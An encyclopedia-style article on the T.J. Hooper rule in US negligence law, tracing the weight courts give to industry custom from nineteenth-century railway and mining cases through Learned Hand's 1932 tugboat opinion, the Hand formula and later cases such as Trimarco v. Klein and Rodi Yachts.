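# The T.J. Hooper rule: why industry custom does not settle due care

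## Negligence and the weight of custom before 1932

Under the T.J. Hooper rule, a principle of US negligence law, an industry's usual practice is evidence of how much care its members owe to others, but a court may still find that the whole industry takes too little. The rule is named after a tugboat in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for two lost coal barges because the tugs had no working radio receivers, even though tug owners did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand's opinion became the standard authority on the point. Lawyers now cite it against companies, including AI developers, that argue in their defense that they met industry standards.

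The rule predates Hand. For half a century, state and federal courts had reached conflicting answers about the weight of custom, mostly in suits by injured railwaymen, miners and factory hands. The legal scholar Richard Epstein traced this history in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992).

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A claimant must prove four elements: that the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty by falling below due care (the level of precaution the law requires), that the claimant suffered harm, and that the breach caused that harm.

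Disputes over custom are nearly always disputes about breach. In a jury trial, the judge explains what due care means, and the jury decides whether the defendant took it. But if no reasonable jury could find a breach on the evidence, the judge directs a verdict for the defendant. The weight given to custom therefore affects whether the judge or the jury decides breach. If custom is dispositive, meaning that it decides the question alone, a company that proves its practice was the usual one wins without the jury deciding whether it took due care. The jury may still find the usual practice negligent if custom is only evidence.

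Custom here means what most members of a trade do about a given risk. Defendants cite it to show that they did what others in the trade do, and claimants cite it to show that a defendant omitted a precaution that others took. The Second Circuit, which later decided *The T.J. Hooper*, allowed a claimant to use custom this way in 1895. In *Flynt Bldg. & Const. Co. v. Brown*, someone had tripped over a wooden runway that builders had laid across a sidewalk. The claimant said that the runway was four inches high with perpendicular sides, and the court allowed evidence that builders usually sloped the sides gradually down to the pavement. Such evidence is persuasive because it shows that the precaution is practicable and that the defendant could have learned of it.

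Custom is harder to interpret when a defendant relies on it as a defense. When nobody in a trade takes a precaution, the reason may be that it costs more than it is worth, or that nobody has yet had to pay damages for leaving it out. The leading early cases added to the difficulty by tying negligence to "ordinary care". Hetcher (2004) remarks in *The Evidentiary Rule of Custom* that this is an odd term for situations in which no relevant custom exists. "Ordinary" could mean the care that people usually take, as employers' lawyers argued, or the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take.

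### Pennsylvania's "unbending test"

They had their clearest success in *Titus v. Bradford*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1890. The Bradford company ran a narrow-gauge railroad. Cars from standard lines did not fit its track, so it lifted the car bodies off their own wheels and set them on narrow trucks. Most of the bodies had flat bottoms and sat securely, according to Quimbee's brief, *Titus v. Bradford, B. & K. R. Co.* Bodies from one line, the "Nypano", had centre plates shaped like the bottom of a saucer, according to Casebriefs' summary, *Titus v. Bradford, B. & K. R. Co.* Where the bearings did not fit, the crew put hardwood blocks under them and fastened the blocks with telegraph wire. A brakeman died in an accident on one of these cars, and the company was sued for setting a broad-gauge body on a narrow-gauge truck. The trial court gave judgment against the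 company, which appealed.

The company's defence was that narrow-gauge railroads routinely did this. The claimant's own witnesses agreed, and the defence showed that at least two other narrow-gauge lines used the same method. No witness called it dangerous, though one "had his doubts".

That gap in the evidence would have been enough to end the case, but Justice Mitchell's opinion went much further. He wrote that even proof that the practice was dangerous would not show that it was negligent, because "reasonably safe" means safe by the usages and ordinary risks of the business. Ordinary usage was "the unbending test of negligence in methods, machinery, and appliances". No jury could find the common way negligent, even if the employer was convinced that a safer way existed. Mitchell relied on an earlier Pennsylvania case about a saw that lacked a spreader, a protective attachment. The court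 there had ruled that the jury should never have considered the missing spreader, since mill owners did not generally use one: "It is not enough that some persons regard it as a valuable safeguard."

Mitchell's concern was who governs a trade. He reasoned that juries must judge individual conduct, but must not set a standard that would "dictate the customs or control the business of the community". The court also had a separate ground for reversing the verdict. The brakeman had accepted the job knowing its risks, because he had worked on the train for five or six months and on the hoist before that. Given that finding and the lack of any evidence of danger, the railroad would probably have won even in a court that gave custom far less weight.

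Pennsylvania still held to the test. In *Leonard v. Herrmann* (1900), Justice Fell gave the best practical argument for it. If a jury could fix the standard of safety in every case, "there would be no means by which an employer could protect himself". Even if he followed his own experience and the best advice available, people "often utterly incompetent" to judge the matter could overrule him afterwards. An Illinois appellate court, in *Chicago & Great Western Ry. Co. v. Armstrong* (1896), likewise defined a reasonably safe method of construction by the usages, customs and ordinary risks of the business.

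A year after *Leonard*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *Cunningham v. Fort Pitt Bridge Works* (1901), which concerned the death of a man who had been helping to slide iron beams, each a little under a ton, along skids by hand. The claimant offered evidence that the trade normally used a crane. Mitchell replied that a method's general use disproves negligence, but its lack of general use does not prove it. Otherwise, a firm that bought the newest and best machine before its rivals could have the purchase held against it. A claimant had to show that the method was both unusual and more dangerous than the ordinary one. This sensibly protected firms that improved on the custom of their trade. Combined with *Titus*, though, it put Pennsylvania workers at a disadvantage, because an employer could win by showing that it had followed custom, while a worker could not win merely by showing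 that the employer had departed from it.

### Maine and the Supreme Court

Maine's highest court had already gone to the other extreme. In *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co.* (1884), the claimant was a contractor who broke rock in a mine at a fixed price per foot. He and his men reached their work from a platform 270 feet down the shaft. In December 1881 the company had a ladder hole, three feet by twenty-six inches, cut in that platform directly behind the opening that the bucket used. The company did not put a rail or light at the hole or warn him about it, and he fell thirty-five feet through it.

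At trial the company wanted to ask the man who had cut the hole, a miner of twenty-five years' experience, whether he had ever seen a railing round a ladder-hole below the surface. It also wanted to ask another miner whether this hole was of the usual kind. The trial judge disallowed the questions, and the higher court agreed. Justice Barrows wrote that it would have made no difference if the company had proved that every mine had cut such holes without guard, light or notice "since the days of Tubal-Cain", the metalworker of the Book of Genesis. He defined ordinary care as the care that persons of ordinary prudence take, and wrote that "'custom' and 'average' have no proper place in its definition".

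This position is stronger than the later T.J. Hooper rule because it kept the jury from hearing about the custom at all. Barrows had narrower reasons for excluding the custom evidence. Jurors needed no expert to tell them that an unmarked hole in a walkway is dangerous. Whether other mines had railings around their ladder-holes also had little bearing on cutting a new hole, without notice, in a platform that men used every day. Barrows doubted that the company could find a single instance of that. The Tubal-Cain passage, like Mitchell's "unbending test", therefore went well beyond what the facts required. Maine's court nevertheless repeated its substance in *Sawyer v. J. M. Arnold Shoe Co.* (1897), where the trial judge had declined to tell jurors that defective machinery would be "any better because others used it".

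The year before *Mayhew*, the U.S. Supreme Court faced a more awkward set of facts in *Wabash Railway Co. v. McDaniels* (1883). Two freight trains collided in Indiana on an August night in 1877 after a telegraph operator named McHenry fell asleep, missed a passing train, and misinformed the dispatcher about where it was. McHenry was seventeen and on his tenth night in the job. McDaniels, a brakeman, lost a leg in the collision.

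Everyone agreed that McHenry had been negligent. But he and McDaniels were treated at trial as fellow servants, and under the law of the time a worker took the risk of a fellow worker's carelessness. McDaniels therefore had to show that the railroad itself had been negligent in hiring the boy. McHenry had spent about a year as a messenger, learning telegraphy from the day operator, who took McHenry's wages of ten dollars a month as the fee. He had then left to work on the harvest. The chief dispatcher approved him without meeting him. The railroad could defend the hiring by pointing to a respectable custom. It regularly trained its operators while they served as messenger boys, other railroads had done the same "with satisfactory results", and boys no older than McHenry had managed the job.

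The railroad asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it owed "ordinary" care in hiring, but the judge changed the word to "proper". On appeal, the company's lawyers argued that ordinary care meant customary care, so the right inquiry was "not what ought to be, but what is, the general practice". They said a worker takes a job on the basis of the trade's existing practice.

Justice Harlan, writing for the court in *Wabash Ry. Co. v. McDaniels*, admitted that some earlier cases contained language supporting the railroad's argument, but he rejected it. He reasoned that a brakeman knows almost nothing about how a railroad picks its telegraph operators, so it is fanciful to suppose that he agreed to the usual method. A rule that held railroads only to their customary practice "would go far towards relieving them of all responsibility whatever" for hiring incompetent people. Jurors could consider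 the general practice as evidence, but they did not have to treat it as conclusive. Harlan required care "fairly commensurate with the perils or dangers likely to be encountered", which meant a good deal of care on a line where lives depended on one operator staying awake.

Twenty years later the same court, the U.S. Supreme Court, treated the matter as settled in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903). Behymer, a brakeman, had climbed onto some standing freight cars at Big Sandy, Texas, on his conductor's orders to let off the brakes. Everyone concerned knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine pulled the cars to the main track and stopped abruptly. The jolt threw Behymer off balance, his trouser leg caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted the jury told that its liability depended on whether the crew had handled the train in the "usual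 and ordinary way". The trial judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had used the care of a person of ordinary prudence.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the railroad's objection needed no discussion. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," he wrote, but "a standard of reasonable prudence" determines what ought to be done, whether or not people usually comply with it. He accepted that freight trains bump and jerk, and that a brakeman ordinarily has no complaint when they do. But customs develop for ordinary circumstances, and the circumstances are not ordinary when a crew knows a man is standing on ice. A jury could therefore find that the crew owed him a gentle stop.

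Holmes called the rule that custom does not settle due care one of "the commonplaces of the law". It was commonplace in the federal courts, but negligence is mostly state law, and Pennsylvania had reaffirmed the opposite view two years earlier.

### What divided the courts

The strongest argument for custom was predictability. A firm can find out what its competitors do, but it can't know in advance what a jury will think after an accident. Custom also carries experience that jurors lack, since a trade that has run a machine for years has usually learned which precautions work. Kelley (1990) offers a deeper defense in *Who Decides?*, in which people stay safe by following shared conventions and relying on others to follow them. On this account, a court in a negligence suit should ask, as a question of fact, what convention the community has accepted, and should not make social policy of its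 own. Kelley traces the rival view, that negligence is conduct that poses an unreasonable foreseeable risk, to Holmes.

That argument is strongest where both sides know the convention and follow it. It is much weaker where one side sets the practice and the other bears its risks, as Harlan's point about the brakeman illustrates. Kelley writes of the norms of the whole community, and the hiring habits of railroad managers are hardly that. The opponents mainly feared letting a trade judge its own conduct. An employer saves the cost of a precaution, while the worker bears most of the loss when it is missing. If the employers' common practice also sets the legal standard, negligence law gives no employer a reason to do better than the rest. The opponents did give up some certainty, but they could answer that a firm that followed custom could still put that fact before the jury, and that, as the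 trial judge told the jury in *McDaniels*, the law presumes diligence until the claimant proves otherwise.

When the barge case came to trial in federal court, the federal precedents were against treating custom as conclusive. But *McDaniels* concerned the choice of an employee and *Behymer* the handling of a train, where a gentle stop required no new equipment. The precedents on equipment were more favorable to defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago & Northwestern Ry. Co. v. Bower* (1916) had confirmed that an employer need not furnish the "latest, best, and safest" appliances, or discard standard ones whenever an improvement appears, provided that those in use are "reasonably safe and suitable". The radio receiver was a recent improvement, and most tugs worked without one. No Supreme Court decision had settled whether a tug without one was reasonably safe, or whether the towing trade's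 own habits could answer that question.

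## The lost barges and the two judgments, 1928 to 1932

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges loaded with coal. The tugs belonged to the Eastern Transportation Company. The last barge in each line, the *Northern 30* behind the *Hooper* and the *Northern 17* behind the *Montrose*, belonged to the Northern Barge Corporation. Both Northern barges sank off New Jersey on March 10 in an easterly gale, after the tugs had taken the crews off them.

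District Judge Coxe tried the case under admiralty law, and so without a jury, in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931). Hand wrote the Second Circuit's opinion on the appeal, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Both held the tug owner liable for the lack of working radios, but they disagreed about the custom of the towing trade. Coxe thought nearly all coastwise tugs used radios and these two had fallen short of that practice. Hand thought tug owners had no general custom of supplying them, so he had to decide whether the lack of a custom was a defense.

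### The voyage and the forecasts

The tows passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage at the mouth of Delaware Bay, around midnight on Thursday, March 8. The weather was fair and the barometer showed only normal fluctuations. Coxe found one disquieting sign that evening, a ring around the moon, which he did not think meant much by itself. The wind rose on Friday morning as the tows neared Atlantic City, some fifty miles past the Breakwater. The *Montrose* turned into the sea at 10:20 a.m. and the *Hooper* at noon, each keeping just enough headway to hold its barges in line. The gale blew at forty to fifty miles an hour for five hours or more and peaked at fifty-six. Water gained on both Northern barges, and their pumps failed.

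The Weather Bureau ordered no storm warning on that coast until 9:30 on Friday morning, hours after the tows had passed shelter. But a station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast the bureau's forecasts by radio at ten every morning and ten every night. Neither of Thursday's forecasts predicted a gale. The morning forecast was for "fair weather to-night", with winds shifting to the east and southeast and "increasing Friday". The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong" and rain on Friday. It went out about two hours before the tows reached the Breakwater, in time for them to put in.

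Four other tugs, the *Mars*, the *Waltham*, the *Menominee* and the *A.L. Walker*, had left the Virginia Capes for the north on the same afternoon, each with three loaded barges. All four put into the Breakwater on Thursday afternoon or evening. Three of their masters testified. Captain Miller of the *Mars* had heard by radio at about noon that the wind would turn easterly and strengthen, and he also disliked the look of the weather. Captain Curtis of the *Waltham* had picked up three reports and Captain Powell of the *Menominee* two, though both admitted that seeing other tugs head in had influenced them. Coxe concluded that none of the three would have stopped without the radio reports. Hand, however, doubted that the morning forecast alone would have persuaded those who followed the first tug in, though he thought that after hearing it they needed little more to persuade them. He also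 remarked that courts seldom get such evidence of what impartial experts thought, "confirmed by their own conduct at the time".

The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* both carried radio receiving sets, but each set was the private property of the tug's master, and neither worked properly. The *Hooper*'s was "practically useless" before the tug left Hampton Roads, and Captain Walton of the *Montrose* admitted that his "home made set" was ineffective. Hand called the sets "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment", and noted that the owner had neither furnished nor supervised them. Later accounts often wrongly describe the tugs as having no radios. The Sixth Circuit, for instance, wrote in *Cherokee Insurance Co. v. E.W. Blanch Co.* (1995) that they "were not equipped with radios to receive storm warnings". Hand may have started the error himself, since he wrote in his opening summary that the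 tugs "did not carry" receiving sets.

### Seaworthiness and the division of the loss

The coal owners sued the barge company, which sued the tug owner for its barges and the coal in its charge. The tug owner denied fault and petitioned to limit its liability. Coxe tried all the claims together.

Much of the argument was about seaworthiness. In *The Titania* (1883), a New York district court had defined a seaworthy ship as one whose repair, equipment and crew make it fit for the ordinary perils of the intended voyage. By that definition, a sound vessel can be unseaworthy because it lacks a piece of equipment.

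The barges were unseaworthy. The master of the *Northern 30* admitted that it leaked twelve to eighteen inches a day before the voyage, and the barge owner's expert conceded that more than five inches made a barge unfit for sea. Coxe found that the *Northern 17* was overloaded with wet coal and that its master had protested in vain. Hand distrusted some of these admissions, writing that "watermen are not given to understatement", and relied mainly on the failure of the pumps. The boiler tubes for the *Northern 30*'s steam pump burst, and its crew could not man the hand pump. On the *Northern 17*, a temporary bulkhead gave way and coal clogged the pump's suction. Hand reasoned that March gales are common on that coast and that a coal barge must be able to survive one.

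The radio question also mattered to the owner's attempt to limit its liability. The limitation statute, in the later wording of *46 USC Appendix 183*, capped a shipowner's liability at the value of its interest in the vessel and the freight then pending if the loss occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge". If the masters had only misjudged the weather, the company could have argued that it had no part in the mistake. Coxe instead found the fault in the tugs' equipment, held that the owner had a duty to supply it, and denied limitation. Hand affirmed the decree without discussing limitation.

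Both companies were at fault, and admiralty courts then divided such losses equally, however unequal the fault. The U.S. Supreme Court had adopted that rule in 1855, partly because it believed the rule would encourage care on both sides. It kept the rule until *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co.* (1975), when it began dividing losses in proportion to fault. The coal owners could recover from both companies, which split that cost. The barge company recovered only half its damages for the barges.

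### Coxe's reliance on common usage

Coxe first cleared the two masters of bad seamanship. He wrote that a tug owner owes its tow reasonable care and skill but is not its insurer. Neither the sky nor the barometer had required the masters to stop on Thursday night. By the time the gale broke, turning back would have been harder on the barges than going on. The other tugs had fared better because their masters had heard the forecasts. Unless the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had a duty to carry working receivers, the charge of negligence "must necessarily fail".

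No statute imposed that duty. The federal radio law applied only to steamers that carried, or were licensed to carry, fifty or more people. Coxe turned instead to *The Titania*, where the court had written that the standard of seaworthiness changes with "advancing knowledge, experience, and the changed appliances of navigation". He added that new devices affect that standard most once they "have become recognized as regular equipment by common usage". On that view, the law requires a device after the trade has adopted it.

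*The Titania* gave custom a larger role than Coxe's quotation suggests. The ship's spare propeller, which weighed four or five tons, had broken loose in a gale and knocked holes in both sides of the hull. The court still found the ship seaworthy, because the propeller had been fastened in keeping with the customs and expert judgment of the time. Coxe did not need to address that part of the decision, since he also relied on custom.

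Coxe took his evidence of usage from Captain Powell, the tug owner's own witness. Powell testified that his company had fitted all its seagoing tugs with efficient radios before March 1928, that he regarded a radio as necessary equipment, and that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had one. Coxe accepted that many of the sets belonged to the masters, but he found their use "so extensive as to amount almost to a universal practice" and held that the owner had a duty to supply effective sets.

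The 90 percent figure was one captain's estimate, but the tugs in the case were roughly consistent with it. At least five of the six had a set on board, and the master of the sixth did not testify. Coxe's inference from the use of radios to a duty on owners to supply them is harder to defend. If masters commonly bring their own radios, that shows radios are useful and affordable, but not that owners usually provide them. Coxe's findings are unclear even about the *Menominee*, because he recorded Powell's evidence that its owner had equipped it but then listed its set among those owned by masters.

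### Hand's reasoning

Hand rejected that step, writing that it was "not fair to say" that coastwise carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. He wrote that "one line alone did it", presumably Powell's company, and that the others relied on their crews, if they relied on anyone. Coxe had counted tugs with a radio on board, whereas Hand counted owners who supplied one. By Hand's count, the Eastern Transportation Company had done what nearly all its competitors did.

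He therefore had to justify the radio on its merits. An adequate set cost little, he wrote, and was reasonably reliable if maintained. It also greatly protected the tow by receiving forecasts twice a day, based on far wider information than a master could gather from the deck. These tugs needed the warning more than most vessels because a line of heavy barges half a mile long can hardly maneuver and cannot safely meet weather that would not trouble a stouter ship. They could learn of such dangers "in no other way", which answered any suggestion that an experienced master could do without a radio, since the sky and the barometer had given no useful warning at midnight.

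This reasoning rests on thin evidence about what a radio set cost and how well it worked in March 1928, when the barges sank. Both matter to whether the owner was careless. Hand wrote that a suitable set "can now be got at small cost", but he was writing in 1932, and neither judge gave a price. Coxe's finding that radio broadcasting was "no new or untried thing" by March 1928 and the working sets on the other tugs supply much of the missing evidence. Hand was weighing the cost of a precaution against the danger, as he later did algebraically in the Hand formula of 1947, but here he put no numbers on either.

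Liability also required that a working radio would have made a difference. Captain Walton testified that he would certainly have put in had he received a report like the evening forecast. Captain Savage of the *Hooper* said much the same, but Hand discounted his answer because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Hand found better evidence in the conduct of the other four tows. If their masters had thought the morning forecast enough reason to put in, he reasoned, the evening one should have removed any doubt. The tug owner blamed the loss on the barges' condition, and Hand agreed that sound barges would probably have survived. But he thought a master should leave a margin of safety, "a coefficient of prudence", and not put a tow through every test it could survive if fit.

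Hand then asked whether it was "a final answer" that the business had not yet generally adopted receivers. He admitted that courts sometimes seemed to treat general practice as the standard of care, and that his own court had encouraged the idea, citing its decisions in *Ketterer v. Armour & Co.* (1917) and *Spang Chalfant & Co. v. Dimon S.S. Corp.* (1932). In *Ketterer*, a household servant had caught trichinosis from cured pork and claimed that the packer should have inspected the meat for the parasite. The Second Circuit reviewed expert testimony that microscopic examination could miss the parasite even after many samples. In a passage later quoted in *Harris v. Armour Co.* (1936), it called the general custom of meat packers "most satisfactory evidence" of ordinary care, and reasoned that a firm which did what everybody else did had met the standard. The value of inspecting the pork was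 much more doubtful than the value of a weather forecast to a tug, though Hand did not draw that distinction.

On the other side he cited *McDaniels* and *Behymer*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to treat usual practice as conclusive, along with *Shandrew v. Chicago, etc., R. Co.* and *Maynard v. Buck*. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He concluded that the courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

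Hand then dismissed the radio statute as irrelevant, saying it prescribed "not a receiving, but a transmitting set", for calling for help. This was wrong. The *Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), as Congress amended it in 1912, required apparatus "capable of transmitting and receiving messages", and *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931) still printed that wording the year before Hand's opinion. Coxe gave a better explanation, that the law did not cover vessels with so few people aboard. Hand was more accurate about the statute's purpose. It required reserve power for the sending set and, on cargo steamers, allowed a crew member who could recognize distress calls to replace the second operator. Congress's decision to exempt small vessels from those requirements is little evidence that a tug could safely do without forecasts.

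### Holding and dictum

Hand's most quoted words, about a precaution that nobody takes, are dictum, which means that the court did not need them to decide the case and they do not bind later courts. No one had proved that every tug owner disregarded radio. Immediately after those words, Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since "some had them, some did not". In such a case, he continued, the court "need not pause", and those who had thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

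How much of the rule is part of the holding depends on which practice is treated as the custom. If it is having a radio on board, opinion in the trade was divided at most, and the decision establishes only that a court may side with the more careful members. If it is the owner's practice of supplying the radio, then "one line alone did it" and the defendant had followed the great majority. That would have been a strong defense under Pennsylvania's "unbending test", and Hand could reject it only by holding that the majority's practice does not settle due care. The second reading fits Hand's question, whether the absence of general adoption was a final answer, better than it fits his statement that there was "no custom at all". On either reading, the tug owner could not win just by showing that most of the trade had yet to adopt the device.

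A divided practice does not by itself show that the less careful owners are negligent. *The Titania* quotes an earlier jury charge by Justice Joseph Story in an insurance case about spare sails. Story observed that many prudent owners carried them, while others did not, either to save money or because they judged the risk differently. He told the jury to ask how vessels of that class were usually equipped in the ship's home port and province. Hand faced a similar division and took the more careful owners as his guide. If their practice were enough to prove the others negligent, the first firm to buy a new device would set the standard for all the rest, which is close to what Justice Mitchell had feared in *Cunningham*. Hand's conclusion is sound because of his earlier findings on the radio's cost, reliability and value, which would have been just as strong if no line had supplied sets.

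The dictum therefore weakens the rule less than it might seem to. The rule also had independent support in *McDaniels*, where the railroad's custom was real and had a good record. The law on equipment was less settled, and Hand did not mention *Bower*, the 1916 decision on employers' appliances. But *Bower* protected only reasonably safe equipment, and Hand had in effect found that a tug without a working receiver was not reasonably safe. Later in 1932, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review his decision.

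Hand gave custom more weight eight years later. In *Bache v. Silver Line, Ltd.* (1940), the owners of a rubber cargo complained that the ship had stacked the bales so high that those at the bottom twisted. They argued that a trade's approval does not always excuse a practice, and Hand agreed, citing *The T.J. Hooper*. But he held that customary standards of stowage become part of the contract of carriage and are ordinarily "the sole measure of the ship's liability". He cited *Ketterer* and *Spang Chalfant* again, this time to support his conclusion.

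The contract explains part of the difference. Both sides in *Bache* could be expected to know how the trade stowed rubber, and a shipper who wanted more protection could bargain for it or pack the rubber in cases. But the barge company had also sued under a contract, for towing, so a contract alone cannot explain why the decisions differed. The stakes also differed greatly. Apart from a few badly twisted bales, the damage came to little more than one percent of the rubber's value, and the cargo owners had not shown what safer stowage or packing would cost. A cheap receiver could have saved two barges and their cargoes. Even in *Bache*, Hand allowed that a court could reject a custom so unreasonable that holding the shipper to it would be unfair, but he required the cargo owners to prove that the custom was that unreasonable.

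## How courts and scholars have used and limited the rule since 1932

Hand's decision was an admiralty case and bound only the federal courts of one region. The rule spread because state courts adopted it, with help from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. The institute publishes Restatements, which set out the common law in numbered sections that courts may choose to adopt. Section 295A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) treats customs as "factors to be taken into account" that "are not controlling where a reasonable man would not follow them". Hurwitz and Lu note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) that a federal appeals court was still using those words in *Alfred v. Caterpillar* (2001).

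Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010), compliance with custom is evidence of due care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departure from custom is evidence of negligence but "does not require" that finding. Solomon (2014) quotes both parts of the rule in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*.

About 250 later opinions cite Hand's decision, including in suits over cigarettes, blood banks and a train derailment. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), the Seventh Circuit applied the rule to written standards as well as unwritten customs, repeating that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability".

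### Custom as the claimant's evidence

In the best-known state decision on custom, the claimant relied on custom to support his case. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass door of his bathtub enclosure when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, no more than a quarter of an inch thick, but it looked like tempered safety glass, and he and his wife had assumed it was. His expert testified that shatterproof glazing had come into common use for bathrooms since the early 1950s. The landlords' managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury assessed the damages at $400,000 and took off 40 percent for Trimarco's carelessness. An intermediate court then dismissed the case, reasoning that even if the custom existed, the landlords had no duty to replace the old door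 unless Trimarco or an earlier accident had warned them of the danger.

New York's highest court unanimously disagreed. Fuchsberg (1982), in *Trimarco v. Klein*, wrote that a custom carries weight partly because it reflects the experience of many people. The custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined within the trade, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to. The jury must also find the custom reasonable, because "customs and usages run the gamut of merit like everything else". Fuchsberg supported that point by quoting Holmes's sentence from *Behymer* rather than Hand.

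The custom the agent described covered new and replacement glass, and Trimarco's door was old, so strictly his landlords had not departed from it by leaving the door alone. The evidence helped him mainly by showing that safety glass was available and that landlords knew why to use it. Fuchsberg left the jury to decide whether the "modest cost" of safety glass, together with the growing custom, had made a once acceptable door unreasonably dangerous. He also approved the trial judge's warning that one landlord's safer practice "does not establish a standard", which partly answers Justice Mitchell's fear in *Cunningham*.

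Trimarco still had to retry liability because the trial judge had told the jury about a statute requiring safety glass in bathrooms, which applied only to glass installed after July 1, 1973. New York courts continued to rely on the decision in his case to admit evidence of custom. In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead* (2004), an appeals court ordered a new trial partly because the judge had limited the testimony of the claimant's consultant on sports and recreational safety.

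Although the rule formally treats both sides alike, in practice, according to Solomon, a claimant who proves a departure from custom has good support for a finding of breach, while a defendant who proves compliance gets little credit for it.

### The Hand formula

If custom does not settle due care, a court needs another way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. Hand offered one fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, in a different case about a sunken barge.

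On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her bargee, or attendant, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether his absence should reduce what the barge's owner recovered.

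Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, went through a century of decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule in them. One, *Clapp v. Young* (1843), had held a schooner liable for breaking loose in a gale in Provincetown Harbor, even though vessels there customarily left nobody aboard. Hand concluded that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

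B < P × L.

Hand offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief", and he put no figures into it. He reasoned that an accident was easy to foresee because crews were constantly shifting barges in a crowded wartime harbor, in haste and during short January days. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner recovered all its damages from the collision but only two-thirds of those from the sinking.

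Hand did not extend this reasoning to the night. He wrote that custom might allow a bargee to sleep ashore at night, and if so, "the situation is one where custom should control". He left the point open and did not explain it. One possible explanation is that the barge owners in a harbor mostly endanger one another. Each saves money by going without a night watchman but risks being hit by a neighbor's barge, so their custom is likely to take account of both the savings and the risk.

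The formula also shows how a whole trade can settle on too little care. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $10 a voyage and removes a 1 in 500 chance of a $20,000 loss. It saves an average of $20,000 ÷ 500, or $40, a voyage. B is $10 and P × L is $40, so an owner who sails without a radio is negligent.

But suppose the owner expects to bear only a fifth of any loss, because the rest will fall on the owners of the barges and the coal. The radio is then worth only $8 to him, so he will not spend $10 on it. Going without it saves him $2 a voyage and costs the others $32. If every tug owner reasons the same way, the custom of the trade is to sail without radios, and that custom is no evidence that radios cost too much. Liability for the whole loss would raise the radio's value to the owner from $8 to $40, and he would buy it. If following custom were a defense, he would lose that incentive. The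 federal limitation statute gave real owners a reason to expect to bear only part of a loss.

### Customers and strangers

The main scholarly objection to the rule is based on the towing contract, which the example leaves out. The barge and coal owners would save $32 a voyage if the tug had a radio, and the tug owner would need a surcharge of only a little over $2 to make buying one worthwhile. Any surcharge between those amounts would benefit both sides. If they can bargain and tugs still sail without radios, perhaps the radio isn't worth having. Its true cost might be $50 a voyage, for instance, and a court that required it would then make towing more expensive than customers wanted.

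Epstein concluded from the history he traced in 1992 that courts should defer to custom where the parties deal by agreement, but not where the defendant injures a stranger. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, a later reply to a more skeptical scholar, he wrote that he still defended custom "in a wide range of tort and contractual contexts". William Landes and Richard Posner drew much the same line between customers and strangers in their economic account of tort law.

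Posner had a chance to apply it as a judge. In April 1988 a crew from the barge company National Marine tied up a barge at a dock on the Chicago Sanitary and Ship Canal. The dock's operator, TDI, received only about one barge a year and employed nobody who knew how to look after one. TDI was slow to hire a crane, and the barge sat for nearly five days without anyone checking its ropes. Then it broke loose and did about $100,000 of damage to another dock and two boats. The trial judge found both companies negligent and assigned two-thirds of the fault to National Marine.

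Posner (1993), in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, called Hand's principle "obviously sound" when the victims have no actual or potential contract with the industry. The owners of the damaged boats could not refuse to do business with a careless barge company or demand a lower price from it, so only liability could make the industry take account of their losses. Customers can do both, so where they are the likely victims, Posner wrote, the market sets a standard of care that reflects their preferences as well as the industry's. He added that "it could be argued" that the main job of tort law is then to protect customers' expectation that a firm will meet that standard.

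The two companies had no written contract with each other, but Posner thought their contracts with shippers tied them together just as closely. Both also faced claims from strangers, so they had reason to divide the safety work as cheaply as possible. By custom, the barge owner moored the barge with enough sound rope, and the dock operator inspected the ropes afterward. National Marine could rely on that custom unless TDI warned it that nobody would inspect. The court sent the case back for findings on whether each company had followed the custom, and told the trial judge not to feel obliged to analyze the costs and benefits of barge transport "from the ground up".

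*Rodi Yachts* made modest use of custom. The custom required both mooring and inspection, and it settled which company had to do what. Neither company used it to excuse skipping a precaution that the whole trade skipped, as the tug owner did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

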